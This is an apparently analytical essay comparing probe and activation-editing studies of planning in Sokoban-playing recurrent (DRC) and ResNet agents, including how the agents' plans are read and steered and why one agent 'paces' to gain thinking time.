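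The box scores of 93.5% and 86.4% measure different things. Taufeeque's group treated each label on each square as a separate yes-or-no question and counted all the answers together, rather than averaging over labels. If they had included "never", every mistake would count once as a false alarm and once as a miss, so the result would equal plain accuracy. A probe that always predicted "never" would then score about 90%, which is higher than either of their results, so they presumably counted only the four directions. As a rough conversion, if each direction had an F1 of 86.4% and "never" had 99%, the macro F1 would be 88.9%, which is within the range that Bush's group found for one-square probes. The two DRCs therefore seem about equally readable, even though one plan comes from hard levels and the other from ordinary ones.

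Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether the probe had predicted the box moves that actually happened. Fifty steps ahead, it had correctly predicted more than 90% of them. This figure can be higher than the overall F1 because it doesn't count predicted pushes that never happened. It also comes only from episodes long enough to have a move 50 steps ahead.

The labels record what the agent eventually did, so if the agent changes its plan, an arrow that correctly showed the earlier plan counts as an error. An F1 below 100% therefore reflects both the probe's mistakes and the agent's later changes of plan, and the score alone cannot separate them.

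### What the probes found in the ResNets

For their ResNet, Taufeeque and colleagues trained only the box probe. Each of the nine blocks contains two ReLU steps, and they joined the outputs of all eighteen into 1,024 numbers per square. They recorded the activations on 1,000 levels from the medium training set. The ResNet had not trained on these levels and solved 59.9% of them.

The probe's F1 was 84.5%, and it predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. A network with no memory therefore also encodes where the boxes will go in a form that a probe can read.

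Probes on single layers of this ResNet did much worse, reaching at most 63.9%, in the early middle layers. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan, so only a probe that reads all of them can recover the whole map. Alternatively, several layers may hold noisy copies of the same arrows, and the all-layer probe may do better by averaging out the noise. Checking whether the single-layer probes fail on the same squares could distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report this.

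Results for the other ResNet were similar. Bush and colleagues trained probes on each of its 24 blocks. The one-square probes for boxes improved up to about layer 10 and those for the agent's path up to about layer 16, and both then became less accurate. The paper shows these scores only in a chart. It explains the pattern by saying that the network first computes how to move the boxes and then what this means for the agent's movements.

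The decline in the last layers also makes sense for a network without memory. The output of the ResNet's final block is used only to choose the next move and estimate the value, so there is no benefit in keeping the rest of the route readable there. The DRC can still use the rest of the route at its next move. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that all three layers of DRC(3,3) are readable at the end of a move.

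A recurrent network's plan can also be concentrated in a few layers. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs them once per move. One-square probes could read the box routes well only in layers 6 to 8, and the agent's path only in layers 8 and 9. Although this network has memory, it starts to represent the boxes' routes in earlier layers than its own path, as the ResNet does. Where the plan appears may therefore depend more on how many separate layers a network has than on whether it has memory.

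Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a DRC(1,1), another small recurrent network. Its box probe had an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels, 12 points below the ResNet's, and was worse at predicting moves far ahead. This counts against the idea that a network with memory always has the more readable plan. But it is weak evidence about the effect of memory itself, because the DRC(1,1) probe had far fewer activations to work with than the ResNet's and the DRC(1,1) is also a weaker player.

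### Can 84.5% and 86.4% be compared?

The ResNet's score is only 1.9 points below that of DRC(3,3), but the experiments behind the two scores differ in several ways, so the small gap doesn't show that the two plans are equally readable.

The ResNet's probe received 1,024 numbers per square and the DRC's received 192, so with five labels they had 5,120 and 960 weights respectively. More inputs give a linear classifier more ways to separate the labels, even if no single activation represents the plan clearly. The fall to 63.9% with a single layer shows how much the ResNet's score depends on the extra inputs. The paper gives no single-layer score for the DRC's box probe, but in the study by Bush and colleagues, one layer of a DRC was enough to read the plan well.

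The levels probably favoured the ResNet as well. The researchers trained and tested its probe on medium levels and the DRC's on hard ones, which tend to have longer solutions and worse traps. But they dropped the first five moves for the DRC, which should have raised its score, and did not say whether they did the same for the ResNet.

The two probes also predicted different labels, because each agent produces its own. An agent that always takes the obvious route is easier to predict than one that sometimes finds a clever route. A weaker agent might therefore get a higher probe score without having a clearer plan, though it might get a lower score if it often pushes boxes back and forth after a mistake.

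A fairer test would run both networks on the same levels, keep those that both solve, and give each probe the same number of inputs. Nobody seems to have published one. For now, the two scores support the modest conclusion that a linear probe can read most box moves from either network, but needs several layers of the ResNet to do so. The known differences in inputs and levels mostly favour the ResNet, so the real gap may well be larger than 1.9 points.

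### What a probe can learn by itself

A high score does not prove that the network computed the plan, because the probe is trained on millions of labelled squares and some labels are easy to predict from the layout of the level. In the small two-box level, for example, the second box stands in a corridor one square wide. The player can reach it only from the left, and so can only push it right. A classifier could label that square correctly without working out how to solve the level.

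A probe can score well while missing the labels that matter most. The winning and losing plans for that level differ in only two labels, and a probe that missed only those two would be right on 62 of 64 squares. F1 gives more weight to the rare arrows than accuracy does, but it still averages over easy and difficult ones. A separate score for squares where the obvious push is wrong would measure foresight better, but neither paper reports one.

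Several controls can measure how much of a score comes from the probe itself. Bush and colleagues ran one of them, probes on the raw board, for both the DRC and the ResNet. For the DRC, the large gap between the first row of the table and the rest shows that a square's immediate surroundings do not determine its label. The gap shows less about the whole board, because the activations at one square can depend on every other square by the end of a move, while the raw-board probe can't see the whole board even with a 7×7 patch.

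An untrained network would make a better comparison. Its convolutions also carry information across the board and mix it nonlinearly, but they haven't been trained to find routes. An experimenter could run it on the boards from the trained agent's games and train a probe on its activations with the same labels. The probe's score would show how much a linear classifier can extract from untrained features. Neither paper reports this test. It would be especially useful for the ResNet's joined layers, because 1,024 random features give a probe far more to work with than 32 do.

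The closest experiment followed the DRC during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves, up to 50 million, and trained new probes on each copy. The probe scores rose steeply at the start and were still slightly below their final level at 50 million. This makes it unlikely that the architecture alone produces a readable map. But the agent's behaviour changed along with its activations. An early copy that wanders about is hard to predict from any input, so its low probe score does not by itself show that it has no plan. Using the trained agent's games for every copy would have removed this difficulty.

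Another common check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If the score stays high, the probe has enough capacity to memorise its training data, and a good result means little. Neither group reports this check either, but it matters less here because a probe with 160 weights is too small to memorise millions of labels, and Bush's group tested it on levels outside its training data.

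Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI held out 20% of the time steps on the hard levels and used them to choose the probe's settings. If they split the data by time step and not by level, neighbouring moves from one episode could have fallen on both sides of the split, and the scores may be somewhat too high because the labels change little from one move to the next. They also report no raw-board comparison for their direction probes, for either network.

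These gaps weaken the evidence from probes but do not remove it. A probe restricted to one square probably could not score 93.5% unless the network had already computed most of what the probe predicts. This is less certain for the ResNet's joined layers.

### Predicting the next five moves

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) also compared a DRC with a feedforward network, but used a different measure. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million moves each. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, search an explicit model of the game. The third was a DRC(3,3), which they classed as an implicit planner. The fourth, which they classed as a non-planner, was a residual convolutional network without the LSTM that usually goes with it. The paper calls this agent IMPALA, after its training method.

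They then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Every version of this network received the current board and the move the agent had just chosen. One version also received part of the agent's internal state: the most visited line of play for MuZero, the hidden states at every tick for the DRC, and the output of the last residual block for the IMPALA agent.

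For MuZero, this raised the accuracy from 40% to 87% when the predictor had 50,000 moves to learn from. Chung and colleagues report a "moderate improvement" for both the DRC and the IMPALA agent. They show these scores only in a chart, so the size of each gain is hard to state exactly.

Even without access to MuZero's plan, the predictor got five moves in a row right 40% of the time. It was a convolutional network followed by a three-layer transformer, and such a network can learn a good deal about how an agent plays from the board alone. This is why a much simpler model is used to find out what the activations contain.

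Chung and colleagues point out two possible explanations for the similar gains in the other two agents. The hidden states may contain plans, or they may just describe the current board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. The experiment does not distinguish between them. Because the second explanation could account for the whole gain in both agents, the result is weaker evidence for a plan than the one-square probes provide.

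Chung and colleagues labeled the IMPALA agent "non-planning" in advance, reasoning that most model-free agents do not behave as if they plan and do badly in games that require planning. The label is therefore not a finding about this agent. The agent also trained only briefly, and DeepMind's ResNet was still far behind DRC(3,3) at a similar stage. Both ResNets with readable plans had trained at least ten times as long as this IMPALA agent.

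They also found that future moves could be predicted about as accurately from the IMPALA agent's last residual block as from all of its blocks together, whereas joining the layers of FAR.AI's ResNet added more than 20 points. But the tasks are different. The next five moves are the part of the plan that a network will use soonest, and the final layers may still encode these moves after they stop encoding the more distant box routes. A powerful predictor may also recover information from one block that a linear probe would miss.

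In a second task, the predictor was trained to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen square, painted blue, within five moves. The internal states of the DRC and the IMPALA agent did not improve its predictions. The information was probably there, at least in the DRC, but the predictor failed to match the blue square with the right place in the hidden state. The predictor's input showed which square was blue, and the work of Bush and colleagues suggests that a DRC's activations at that square would show whether the agent was going to step on it. Chung and colleagues suggest instead that the agents ignored the blue paint because it had no effect on their reward. A probe that reads each square separately avoids the matching problem.

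If the goal is only to predict what the agent will do next, reading its activations may not be the best method. Chung and colleagues also trained a model of the game, let the DRC and the IMPALA agent play five moves ahead in it, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than giving the predictor the plans of the explicit planners, MuZero and Thinker. But when the model was less accurate, predictions of future moves generally lost more accuracy than those based on the explicit planners' plans.

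## Changing the plan by editing activations

A linear probe can show that the activations encode a box's route, but the network might not use that route to choose its moves. The network could encode the route only to estimate value, which depends heavily on how many steps remain. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a linear probe on the whole board could reproduce their DRC's value estimate almost exactly, and they think the probe probably did so by counting the squares the agent would still step on.

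Editing the activations can distinguish these possibilities. If the network uses the arrow under a box, changing it from "up" to "right" should make the agent push the box right. If the arrow is a by-product, the edit should not affect the agent's moves. Neither result is conclusive. An edit may fail because it was too weak or because the network stores another copy of the arrow elsewhere. It may also seem to work because an agent with scrambled activations sometimes does the intended thing by accident. Experimenters therefore need to look for a specific change in behaviour, and ideally compare the edit with a random one of the same size.

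### Two ways to edit

Both groups edited the activations using the probe's weights. Moving the activations along the weight vector for one label raises the probe's output for that label more than any other change of the same length.

Bush and colleagues simply added the vector:

g' = g + w

Here g is the cell state of one layer at one square, and w is the probe's weight vector for that square's desired label.

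Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that lifts the probe's output to a chosen level α. If h stands for the activations and p for the probe's vector, the edited activations are

h' = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

The edit is parallel to p because any component perpendicular to p would make it larger without changing the output. Dividing by |p|² gives the edit the length needed to raise the output to α, and the max makes the edit zero if the output has already reached α.

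Suppose there are only two activations, h = (1, 2), with p = (3, 4) and α = 30. The probe's output is 3×1 + 4×2 = 11. Adding p gives (4, 6) and an output of 36. The smallest edit that reaches α has to raise the output by 19. Since |p|² is 25, it adds 19/25 = 0.76 of p, which gives (3.28, 5.04) and an output of exactly 30.

Plain addition raises the output by 25 here, whatever its starting value. An output of 40 would become 65, while the other formula would leave it at 40. Taufeeque's group also set the outputs for the four competing labels to zero, so that an edit towards "up" removed any existing evidence for "left" or "never". They say that effects on hard levels appear only with this more precise method, but they report no success rates for plain addition on those levels.

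### Sending the DRC the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested their DRC(3,3) on two sets of 200 handmade levels, each set made up of 25 designs in eight orientations. Every level has a short route and a long one, and the agent takes the short one without edits. They edited its activations to try to make it solve the level by the long route.

In one set, the choice concerns the agent's own path to the part of the board that holds the boxes and targets. Here is a simplified level of this kind, with one box instead of four:

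```
#########
#@×××   #
#↓### $.#
#       #
#########
```

The short route along the top solves the level in six moves, and the route around the bottom takes eight. The edit adds the agent probe's "never" vector on the squares marked × and its "down" vector on the square marked ↓. In the other set, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can travel by a short or a long route. The edit there adds the box probe's "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector on the box's starting square.

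The experimenters made the "never" edits at every move of the episode. They repeated the directional edit only until the agent stepped onto the marked square or pushed the box off it. They edited one layer at a time and used five separately trained probes. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar length.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
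|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did better than the random ones in every row, but the random vectors did surprisingly well. For the agent's route at layer 3, the random vectors had a mean success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across the five sets, so at least one set must have succeeded in roughly 70% of levels. Presumably, almost any disruption to the activations at the short route's squares can make the agent avoid that route. The box result at layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced it. At layer 1, the probe vectors beat the random ones by only 25 points on the box's route.

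Another difficulty is that the "never" vector may partly represent walls, since every wall square has the label "never". When the experimenters added a real wall across a planned route, the DRC found a new route around it. An edit that made floor look like wall could have the same effect without directly changing the plan. The team also tried the directional edits alone, which avoids this problem. Success fell in both sets of levels, but much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Bush and colleagues take this to mean that the DRC plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares marked "never". It could also mean that many of the successes with the agent's route depended on making the short way look blocked.

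Some of their other edits do not have this weakness. They returned to the 200 corridor levels described at the start, which their DRC never solves without thinking steps, and used only directional vectors. Applied to the small two-box level, one edit would mark the near target with "right" in the agent's path, meaning that the agent would walk over it into the corridor. Another would mark the first box with "up", so that it would move out of the way. Both kinds of edit could make the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, but the results depended heavily on the layer.

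This is strong evidence that the DRC uses the plan. Damage to the network could make it take a needlessly long route, but is unlikely to make it play better. The edit to the agent's path is especially informative because it does not specify what to do with the first box. The DRC still moved that box aside, so some later computation must have accounted for the conflict between pushing it onto the target and following the edited path.

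At layer 2, the edit to the agent's path was highly successful, but the edit to the box's route did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edit was much more successful than the agent edit. Bush's group suggests that the network detects conflicts between parts of the plan at layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. Their probes read box routes best at layer 2, so the layer with the most readable plan isn't necessarily the best one to edit.

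Weak edits changed too little, and very strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range. Marking two or three squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak but hurt when they were strong.

### Edits on hard levels

Handmade levels with two clear alternatives are a favourable setting for changing the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues instead tested their DRC(3,3) on the hard Boxoban levels, at ordinary moments of play. They edited the activations at the square where the box or the agent stood and checked whether it then moved in the chosen direction.

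They report two success rates. A box or agent about to move in one direction has three other directions it could take, and the average rate counts each of these as a separate case, for a total of 24,000. The best-case rate counts each of 8,000 cases as a success if an edit towards any of the three directions worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The table also includes the probes for the next box and the next target.

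| Probe used for the edit | F1 score | α | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 30 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 10 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 40 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 30 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The team tried a range of values for α and kept the best for each probe, so these rates are somewhat optimistic. They also did not test random vectors. However, an edit that made the agent push the box in a random one of the four directions would match the intended direction 25% of the time. The box edits averaged 49.3%, well above that, so they do control the direction to some extent.

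The best-case rate of 82.5% overstates how reliably an experimenter can steer a box, because it counts a case as a success if any of three attempts works. Random pushes would succeed in 58% of cases by this measure, and independent attempts that each worked 49.3% of the time would succeed in 87%, slightly more than the observed rate. The average success rate is a better measure of reliability, and it shows that the edit fails about half the time.

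### Why the two studies disagree about the agent's path

Edits to the agent's path were the most successful kind in one study, with a success rate of up to 98.8%, but succeeded only 7.1% of the time in the other. The two networks are similar, so most of the difference probably comes from what each experiment required the network to do.

In the handmade levels, both routes lead to a solution and the boxes go to the same places either way, so an edit to the agent's path doesn't contradict the rest of the plan, as it usually would on hard levels. In the small two-box level, the agent's correct first move is down. Moving right makes the level unsolvable, and moving up or left only wastes steps. An edit towards any of these three moves would have to overcome a box plan that is still intact on every other square.

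The edits also differed in size. Bush's group blocked the entire short route at every move and marked the start of the long one. When they left out the blocking, their success at steering the agent's path dropped sharply. Taufeeque's group edited a single square. Their agent label gives the direction in which the agent leaves a square, so they were trying to change its next move, whereas Bush's group marked squares ahead of the agent.

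Taufeeque's group found the same contrast in their own levels. In one, a single box stands beside a target and the agent can reach it by two equally good paths. Without edits, the agent walked three steps along one path, came back and took the other. When the team edited the activations on the first step to add the arrows for either path, the agent followed that path to the end. In levels where the boxes had several workable routes, the agent edit had less influence and the box edit had more. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC prioritizes the box routes and uses the agent's path as secondary guidance.

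This account fits both sets of results. If it is right, an edit to the agent's path succeeds unless the box plan determines the agent's next step. Repeating the single-square edit on the handmade levels, or the route-blocking edit on hard levels, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the levels and how much from the type of edit.

### Edits that the DRC overrides

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, box edits seem to work only when the new direction does not lead to a *naive deadlock*, such as pushing a box against a wall that it will later have to leave. If so, marking the first box with "down" in the small two-box level would probably have no effect on the DRC, because pushing that box down would put it in a corner.

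Their tentative explanation is that they edited only the square where the box or agent stood, so the activations on the surrounding squares still encoded the old plan and the network had to work with contradictory information. In their later paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a pruning of blocked routes that could also make deadlocks especially hard to impose. If an edited arrow points at a wall, the pruning could erase it within a few ticks, before the agent acts on it. Nobody seems to have tracked an edited arrow from tick to tick to see whether this happens.

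The evidence that deadlocks account for most failures is thin. Three independent attempts would produce a similar rise from the average to the best-case success rate whatever caused the failures, so the rise does not show that deadlocks are responsible. Comparing success rates for edits that would and would not cause a deadlock would answer the question, but the paper does not report them separately.

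An edited plan can also disappear once the editing stops. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque's team used box edits on the first four steps to impose a roundabout route, and the agent followed it. When they made no edit on the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter route. They report that the DRC usually replaces a suboptimal plan in this way. When two options are equally good, as with the two paths to the single box, an edit can make the agent stick to one of them.

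The DRC's design helps explain the difference. The network keeps computing routes from the board at every tick, and training has favoured shorter solutions, so later ticks may undo an edit that imposes a roundabout plan. When an edit selects between two equally good paths, the bias toward shorter solutions does not work against it.

Even so, the DRC does not always replace a plan when a better one becomes available. Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through an episode to open a shorter route for a box. The DRC switched to the new route in three of the five levels they illustrate and kept the old one in the other two. They conjecture that it treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives. If so, an edit that laid out a whole route from the box to the target might last longer than one that changed a single arrow.

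### Editing the 24-block ResNet

Bush and colleagues repeated both route tests on their ResNet, editing the output of one block at a time. They had to multiply the probe vectors by four. A nine-layer DRC needed the same factor, so the ResNet's lack of memory may not be the reason. They show the ResNet's success rates only in a chart without printed numbers, so the rates can't be compared exactly with the DRC's.

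As they describe the chart's broad pattern, edits at the first block were very successful in both sets of levels, which is unexpected because the probes read the plan more accurately in later blocks. Edits to the agent's path continued to work in deeper blocks than edits to the box's route.

Bush's group suggests that the ResNet forms an initial plan in its lowest block and refines it in later blocks, which would make the early plan easier to change. They show some evidence of refinement. In one level, the map decoded from the first block shows two boxes going to the same target, and later blocks redirect one of them. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the ResNet has a successful plan by the tenth block.

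However, a plan in the first block would be surprising. If the ResNet has 3×3 filters like the DRC's, the block's two convolutions can combine information only from squares up to two steps away. Layer normalisation might add some board-wide averages, but not the positions of distant walls or targets. The block's activations could therefore support local guesses, such as that a box beside a wall will slide along it, but not a worked-out route across the board. An arrow map decoded from them may look like an early plan even if it consists entirely of such guesses.

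The first block is also where an edit could most easily change the network's representation of the board rather than its plan. If the "never" vector there resembles the pattern for a wall, the remaining 23 blocks would receive a board on which the short route is blocked and would plan around the obstacle. The edits would then work best at the first block because nearly the whole network comes after it. The team's comparison with random vectors does not rule this out, because a random vector is unlikely to resemble the pattern for a wall.

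The results from deeper blocks are better evidence that the ResNet uses a plan, because each square's activations there can reflect the whole board and fewer blocks remain to plan a new route around an apparent wall. The probes suggest that the ResNet works out the box's route first and the agent's path afterwards. That would explain why edits to the agent's path work in later blocks than edits to the box's route. Once the ResNet has turned the box's route into a path for the agent, changing the box's route would no longer affect the next move.

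Two further experiments could separate the explanations. One would edit the ResNet's first block and then probe the tenth to see whether the whole route had changed. The other would repeat the corridor test on the ResNet, since directional edits alone helped the DRC solve levels it normally failed in that test. Without these experiments, the ResNet's first-block result is weaker evidence for a plan than a similar success rate in the DRC would be.

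### The missing test on the nine-block ResNet

Taufeeque and colleagues list a "causal plan representation in a ResNet model" among their results. Their appendix on that network reports probe results but no edits, so they test only the first half of their definition of a causally represented plan. Their appendix on the small DRC(1,1) also lacks edits, so the omission is not specific to the feedforward network.

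The probe's high F1 score doesn't show that editing this ResNet's activations with it would work. On their DRC(3,3), the probe for the next box scored slightly higher than the probe for the agent's direction, yet edits with either rarely worked. Edits did work on the other group's ResNet, which makes it more likely that this one also uses its plan, but the two designs differ too much to be sure.

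Editing the nine-block ResNet would also be harder than editing the DRC, because the experimenters' best probe for the ResNet reads all nine blocks together. In the DRC, the cell states and outputs of all three layers are available together at the end of a move, so an experimenter can change them in one step before the next move begins. The ResNet computes its layers one after another, so an edit near the start changes all the later activations before the experimenter reaches them. The smallest edit calculated from the original activations would then no longer be correct. The experimenter could recompute the edit at each layer or use a single-layer probe, but single-layer probes read the plan much less well.

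A smaller complication is that the probe reads the activations just after a ReLU. Editing them along the probe's vector could make some of them negative, and the following layers have never received such values. The experimenter would have to limit the edit or make it before the ReLU. The test is still possible, but until someone runs it, we won't know whether this ResNet acts on its readable plan.

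### What memory changes

If δ is an edit made to the DRC's state at move t, the state at the next move is

s_{t+1} = F(s_t + δ, e_{t+1})

where F stands for the three ticks and e_{t+1} is the newly encoded board. The edit is still part of the input, and the network may preserve it, build on it or erase it. In a ResNet, no trace of δ remains unless it changed the agent's move and so changed the board. An experimenter who wants to keep a ResNet on an edited plan therefore has to make the edit again at every move.

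Adding the same vector at every move can have a larger effect in the DRC than in the ResNet, because the additions build up in the DRC's cell state. Suppose the forget gate at some square stays at 0.9, so the cell state keeps 90% of its content at each tick. After three ticks, 73% of an added vector is still there when the experimenter adds it again. With enough repetitions, the total approaches 3.7 times the original vector. These numbers are only an illustration, since the gates vary and the edit itself can change them. The formula with a fixed level α avoids most of this build-up because it adds only enough to bring the probe's output up to α.

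Memory can also counteract an edit. When an experimenter edits the activations at one square in a DRC, the plan stored at the other squares remains and may return the network to its original plan. A ResNet stores no plan between steps, so it computes its usual plan from the board again unless the experimenter repeats the edit.

An edit to a ResNet can still have a lasting effect by changing where the agent stands on the board. In the simplified level above, suppose the edit makes the agent step down once and the experimenter then stops. The agent now needs seven more moves by either route, so it might go on or turn back. If the experimenter edits for one more move and the agent steps down again, the long route needs only six more moves and the top route needs eight. A competent ResNet would then finish the long route without further editing. A DRC might do so after a single step, because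 its memory could break the tie.

Neither group's main experiments measure whether an edited plan persists after the editing stops. Bush and colleagues kept the "never" edits going throughout each episode, in both the DRC and the ResNet, and Taufeeque's group measured whether an edit changed the next movement of a box or agent. The latter group's toy levels show that an edited plan can persist in a DRC after the editing stops, but these levels are individual examples. A direct comparison would edit both kinds of network for one move, at a point where two routes are equally long, and count how often each agent stayed on the chosen route afterward.

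## Pacing: moves that buy time to compute

Because the DRC carries its state from one move to the next, it can use every move to compute, even one that achieves nothing on the board. In ordinary play, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box before it begins to solve the puzzle. It loses 0.1 points for each of these steps. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing* and argue that the agent does it to gain time to plan.

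In one medium-difficulty level, the agent moves down, up, down, up and down again before it pushes a box. With six thinking steps before its first move, it walks straight to the first box and then plays the same solution.

### How often the DRC paces

To count such episodes, the team looked for *cycles*, sequences of moves that return to the starting state without moving a box. They ran DRC(3,3) on the medium validation levels without thinking steps and merged overlapping cycles, which left 13,702. If they used all 50,000 levels in that set, there was about one cycle for every 3.6 levels.

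Most of the cycles start within the first five steps of an episode. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues on their later work, gives a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so some cycles must start much later. Pausing early is sensible because by its fourth move the DRC has run only 12 ticks on the new level, and one bad push can already make the level unsolvable.

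### When a detour is worth its price

Pacing looks wasteful, but the reward can favour it. Let x be the board, s the network's state before a cycle of N moves, s′ its state afterwards, and V the return the agent can expect. The cycle pays if

γᴺ V(x, s′) − 0.1 (1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) > V(x, s)

The cycle changes the network's state but leaves the board as it was before, so it is worthwhile only if the new state leads to sufficiently better play.

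In the small two-box level, an agent might find the seventeen-move solution, or it might make the greedy push and wander until the episode ends. With the discount of 0.97, the solution is worth about 6.3 points at the start and the failure about −2.2. If the agent first walks left, up, right and down, these values fall to about 5.2 and −2.4.

An agent that would certainly fail without the detour benefits if the extra time gives it even a 2% chance of success. An agent with an even chance of solving the level benefits only if the detour raises that chance to at least 58%. If the chance is already above 87%, the detour is not worth taking, even if it makes success certain. Training should therefore favour pacing mainly where the network does not yet have a good plan.

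### The plan when a cycle starts

Taufeeque and colleagues used the box probe to check this. They compared the plan during cycles with the plan at the same part of the episode in levels where the agent was not in a cycle. They matched steps this way because cycles start early, when most plans are still incomplete. They measured the probe's F1 score and the plan's length, which they calculated by following the chains of arrows that begin at boxes and counting the squares.

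| Measure | In cycles | Matched steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start, hard levels | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Change in F1 per step, hard levels | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
| Change in plan length per step, hard levels | +2.03 squares | +1.37 squares |
| Change in F1 per step, medium levels | +1.40 points | +0.84 points |

The first row supports the prediction. When the agent starts to pace, its plan matches its later behaviour much less well than plans do at the same stage of other episodes. The plan then improves during the cycle. This improvement must come from the network's activations, because no box moves during a cycle, so the correct box labels stay the same.

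The plan's faster growth in cycles doesn't show that the network computes in some special way during them, because a poor plan has more room to improve. On hard levels, the F1 score in cycles starts 48.9 points short of perfect and gains 0.96 points per step, which is 2.0% of the shortfall. At matched steps, the shortfall is 31.9 points and the gain per step is 1.9% of it. Relative to the shortfall, the plan improves about equally fast whether or not the agent is pacing. This is still consistent with the case for pacing, which requires only that the plan improves before the agent commits to a push.

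The gains are also small. At 0.96 points per step, a four-move cycle adds about 4 points, and the agent would need about 18 steps to reach the score where the other episodes started. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the pacing agent in their slides as "waiting for the eureka moment". These averages could come from a few sudden improvements among many cycles that change little, but they could also come from slow, steady progress.

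Levels in which the agent paces are probably harder than the rest. The matching controls for when a cycle starts but not for the level's difficulty, so part of the 17-point gap in F1 may be due to differences between levels. Matching levels by solution length as well would reduce this problem.

### Giving the agent the time for free

If the agent paces because it needs time to compute, giving it that time before it moves should make pacing unnecessary. Taufeeque et al. tested this by giving the DRC thinking steps at the start of each medium level and counting the cycles in the first five steps of play. With six thinking steps, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. The remaining quarter may be accidents, or the agent may have needed more than six thinking steps on those levels.

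Thinking steps also shorten many solutions. Every solution earns the same 14 points before the step penalty, so on levels solved both with and without thinking steps, a higher score means fewer moves. Six thinking steps shortened the solution on 19.0% of all levels and lengthened it on 5.3%. Removing cycles would shorten solutions, but the team does not report how much of the saving comes from cycles. Extra time can also lead the agent to a worse route. In one level that took longer, the DRC began with a different box after thinking and had to walk back for the others.

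A second test replaced individual cycles with thinking steps. The experimenters recorded where each cycle occurred, reran the level, and gave the agent N thinking steps just before it would have started a cycle of N moves, so the network ran for the same number of ticks while the player stood still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps as it had after the original cycle. The median solution of an unfiltered training level takes 30 moves, so this often covers most or all of the remaining solution.

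The results agree even though the network receives different inputs in the two cases. During a real cycle, the player's position changes at almost every step, while during thinking steps the board stays the same. If the movement itself mattered, for example because the agent had to visit a square before it could work out a route from there, standing still would not have been a good substitute.

The team also checked for cycles in the N steps after the thinking steps and found none in 82.4% of episodes. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as 82.39% of cycles having disappeared and say it confirms that the network uses cycles to form a plan. But if the agent would otherwise have made a two-move cycle, the count covers only the next two moves and misses any cycle that begins on the third. The long agreement between paths is better evidence that most cycles had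 disappeared.

Both results depend on how the agent chose its moves. The paper does not say whether, in these evaluations, the agent always took the policy's most probable move or drew moves at random according to the policy's probabilities. If it always took the most probable move, rerunning a level without thinking steps would reproduce every cycle exactly, so any change must come from the thinking steps. If it drew moves at random, some cycles would disappear on a second run even without thinking steps. Rerunning the levels from the same points without thinking steps would measure what share of cycles disappear this way.

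The choice matters less for the 75% reduction in early cycles, because that test compares totals over whole runs rather than singling out cycles that have already happened. Random choices would produce accidental cycles in both runs.

### Offering a cheaper way to wait

These tests all use a trained network. They show that thinking steps can replace cycles, but not why training produced the cycles. To study the incentive to cycle, Taufeeque's group trained DRC(3,3) again with a fifth action, "do nothing". They varied its penalty between 0.05 and 0.1, kept the penalty for a move at 0.1, and trained with three random seeds for 800 million steps.

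Idle steps replaced cycles, and the total of idle steps and steps spent in cycles stayed about level. This suggests that training leaves the agent needing a certain number of spare steps, which it gets by walking in circles when it has no easier way to wait. If cycles were only navigation errors, the option to idle would have given the agent no reason to stop making them.

In the small two-box level, waiting lowers the agent's return mostly because the discount shrinks later rewards. Delaying the seventeen-move solution by four steps loses about 1.1 points at the full idling penalty and 0.9 at half the penalty. If the retrained networks used the same discount, halving the penalty reduced the loss from a four-step wait by only about a sixth, so it is not surprising that the total amount of waiting stayed roughly constant.

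Idling has other advantages over walking. Leaving a square and returning takes at least two moves, while the agent can idle for just one step. Standing still also leaves the agent's path to the first box unchanged, so the network does not have to keep revising it. Even the original agent could stand still by walking into a wall, but only when it was next to one, and it still incurred the full penalty of 0.1.

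The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%, so the networks being compared differ in skill as well as in how they wait. A weaker player might need more time to plan, or it might have learned less about how to use the time. An unchanged total could therefore result from two opposite effects, one from the lower-penalty action and one from weaker play. With three seeds, it is also hard to tell how much the totals vary by chance.

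The agent that Bush and colleagues trained could provide a further test because it was able to stand still from the start of training. It also solves more medium and hard levels when the experimenters hold it still for up to five steps. If agents generally seek extra steps to compute, this one should often stand still early in difficult levels and seldom walk in circles.

### Is pacing purposeful?

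Calling pacing "purposeful" could mean only that training reinforced it because it led to better results. The evidence for this is fairly strong, especially from the retraining experiment. It could also mean that the agent detects when its plan is inadequate and paces in response, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

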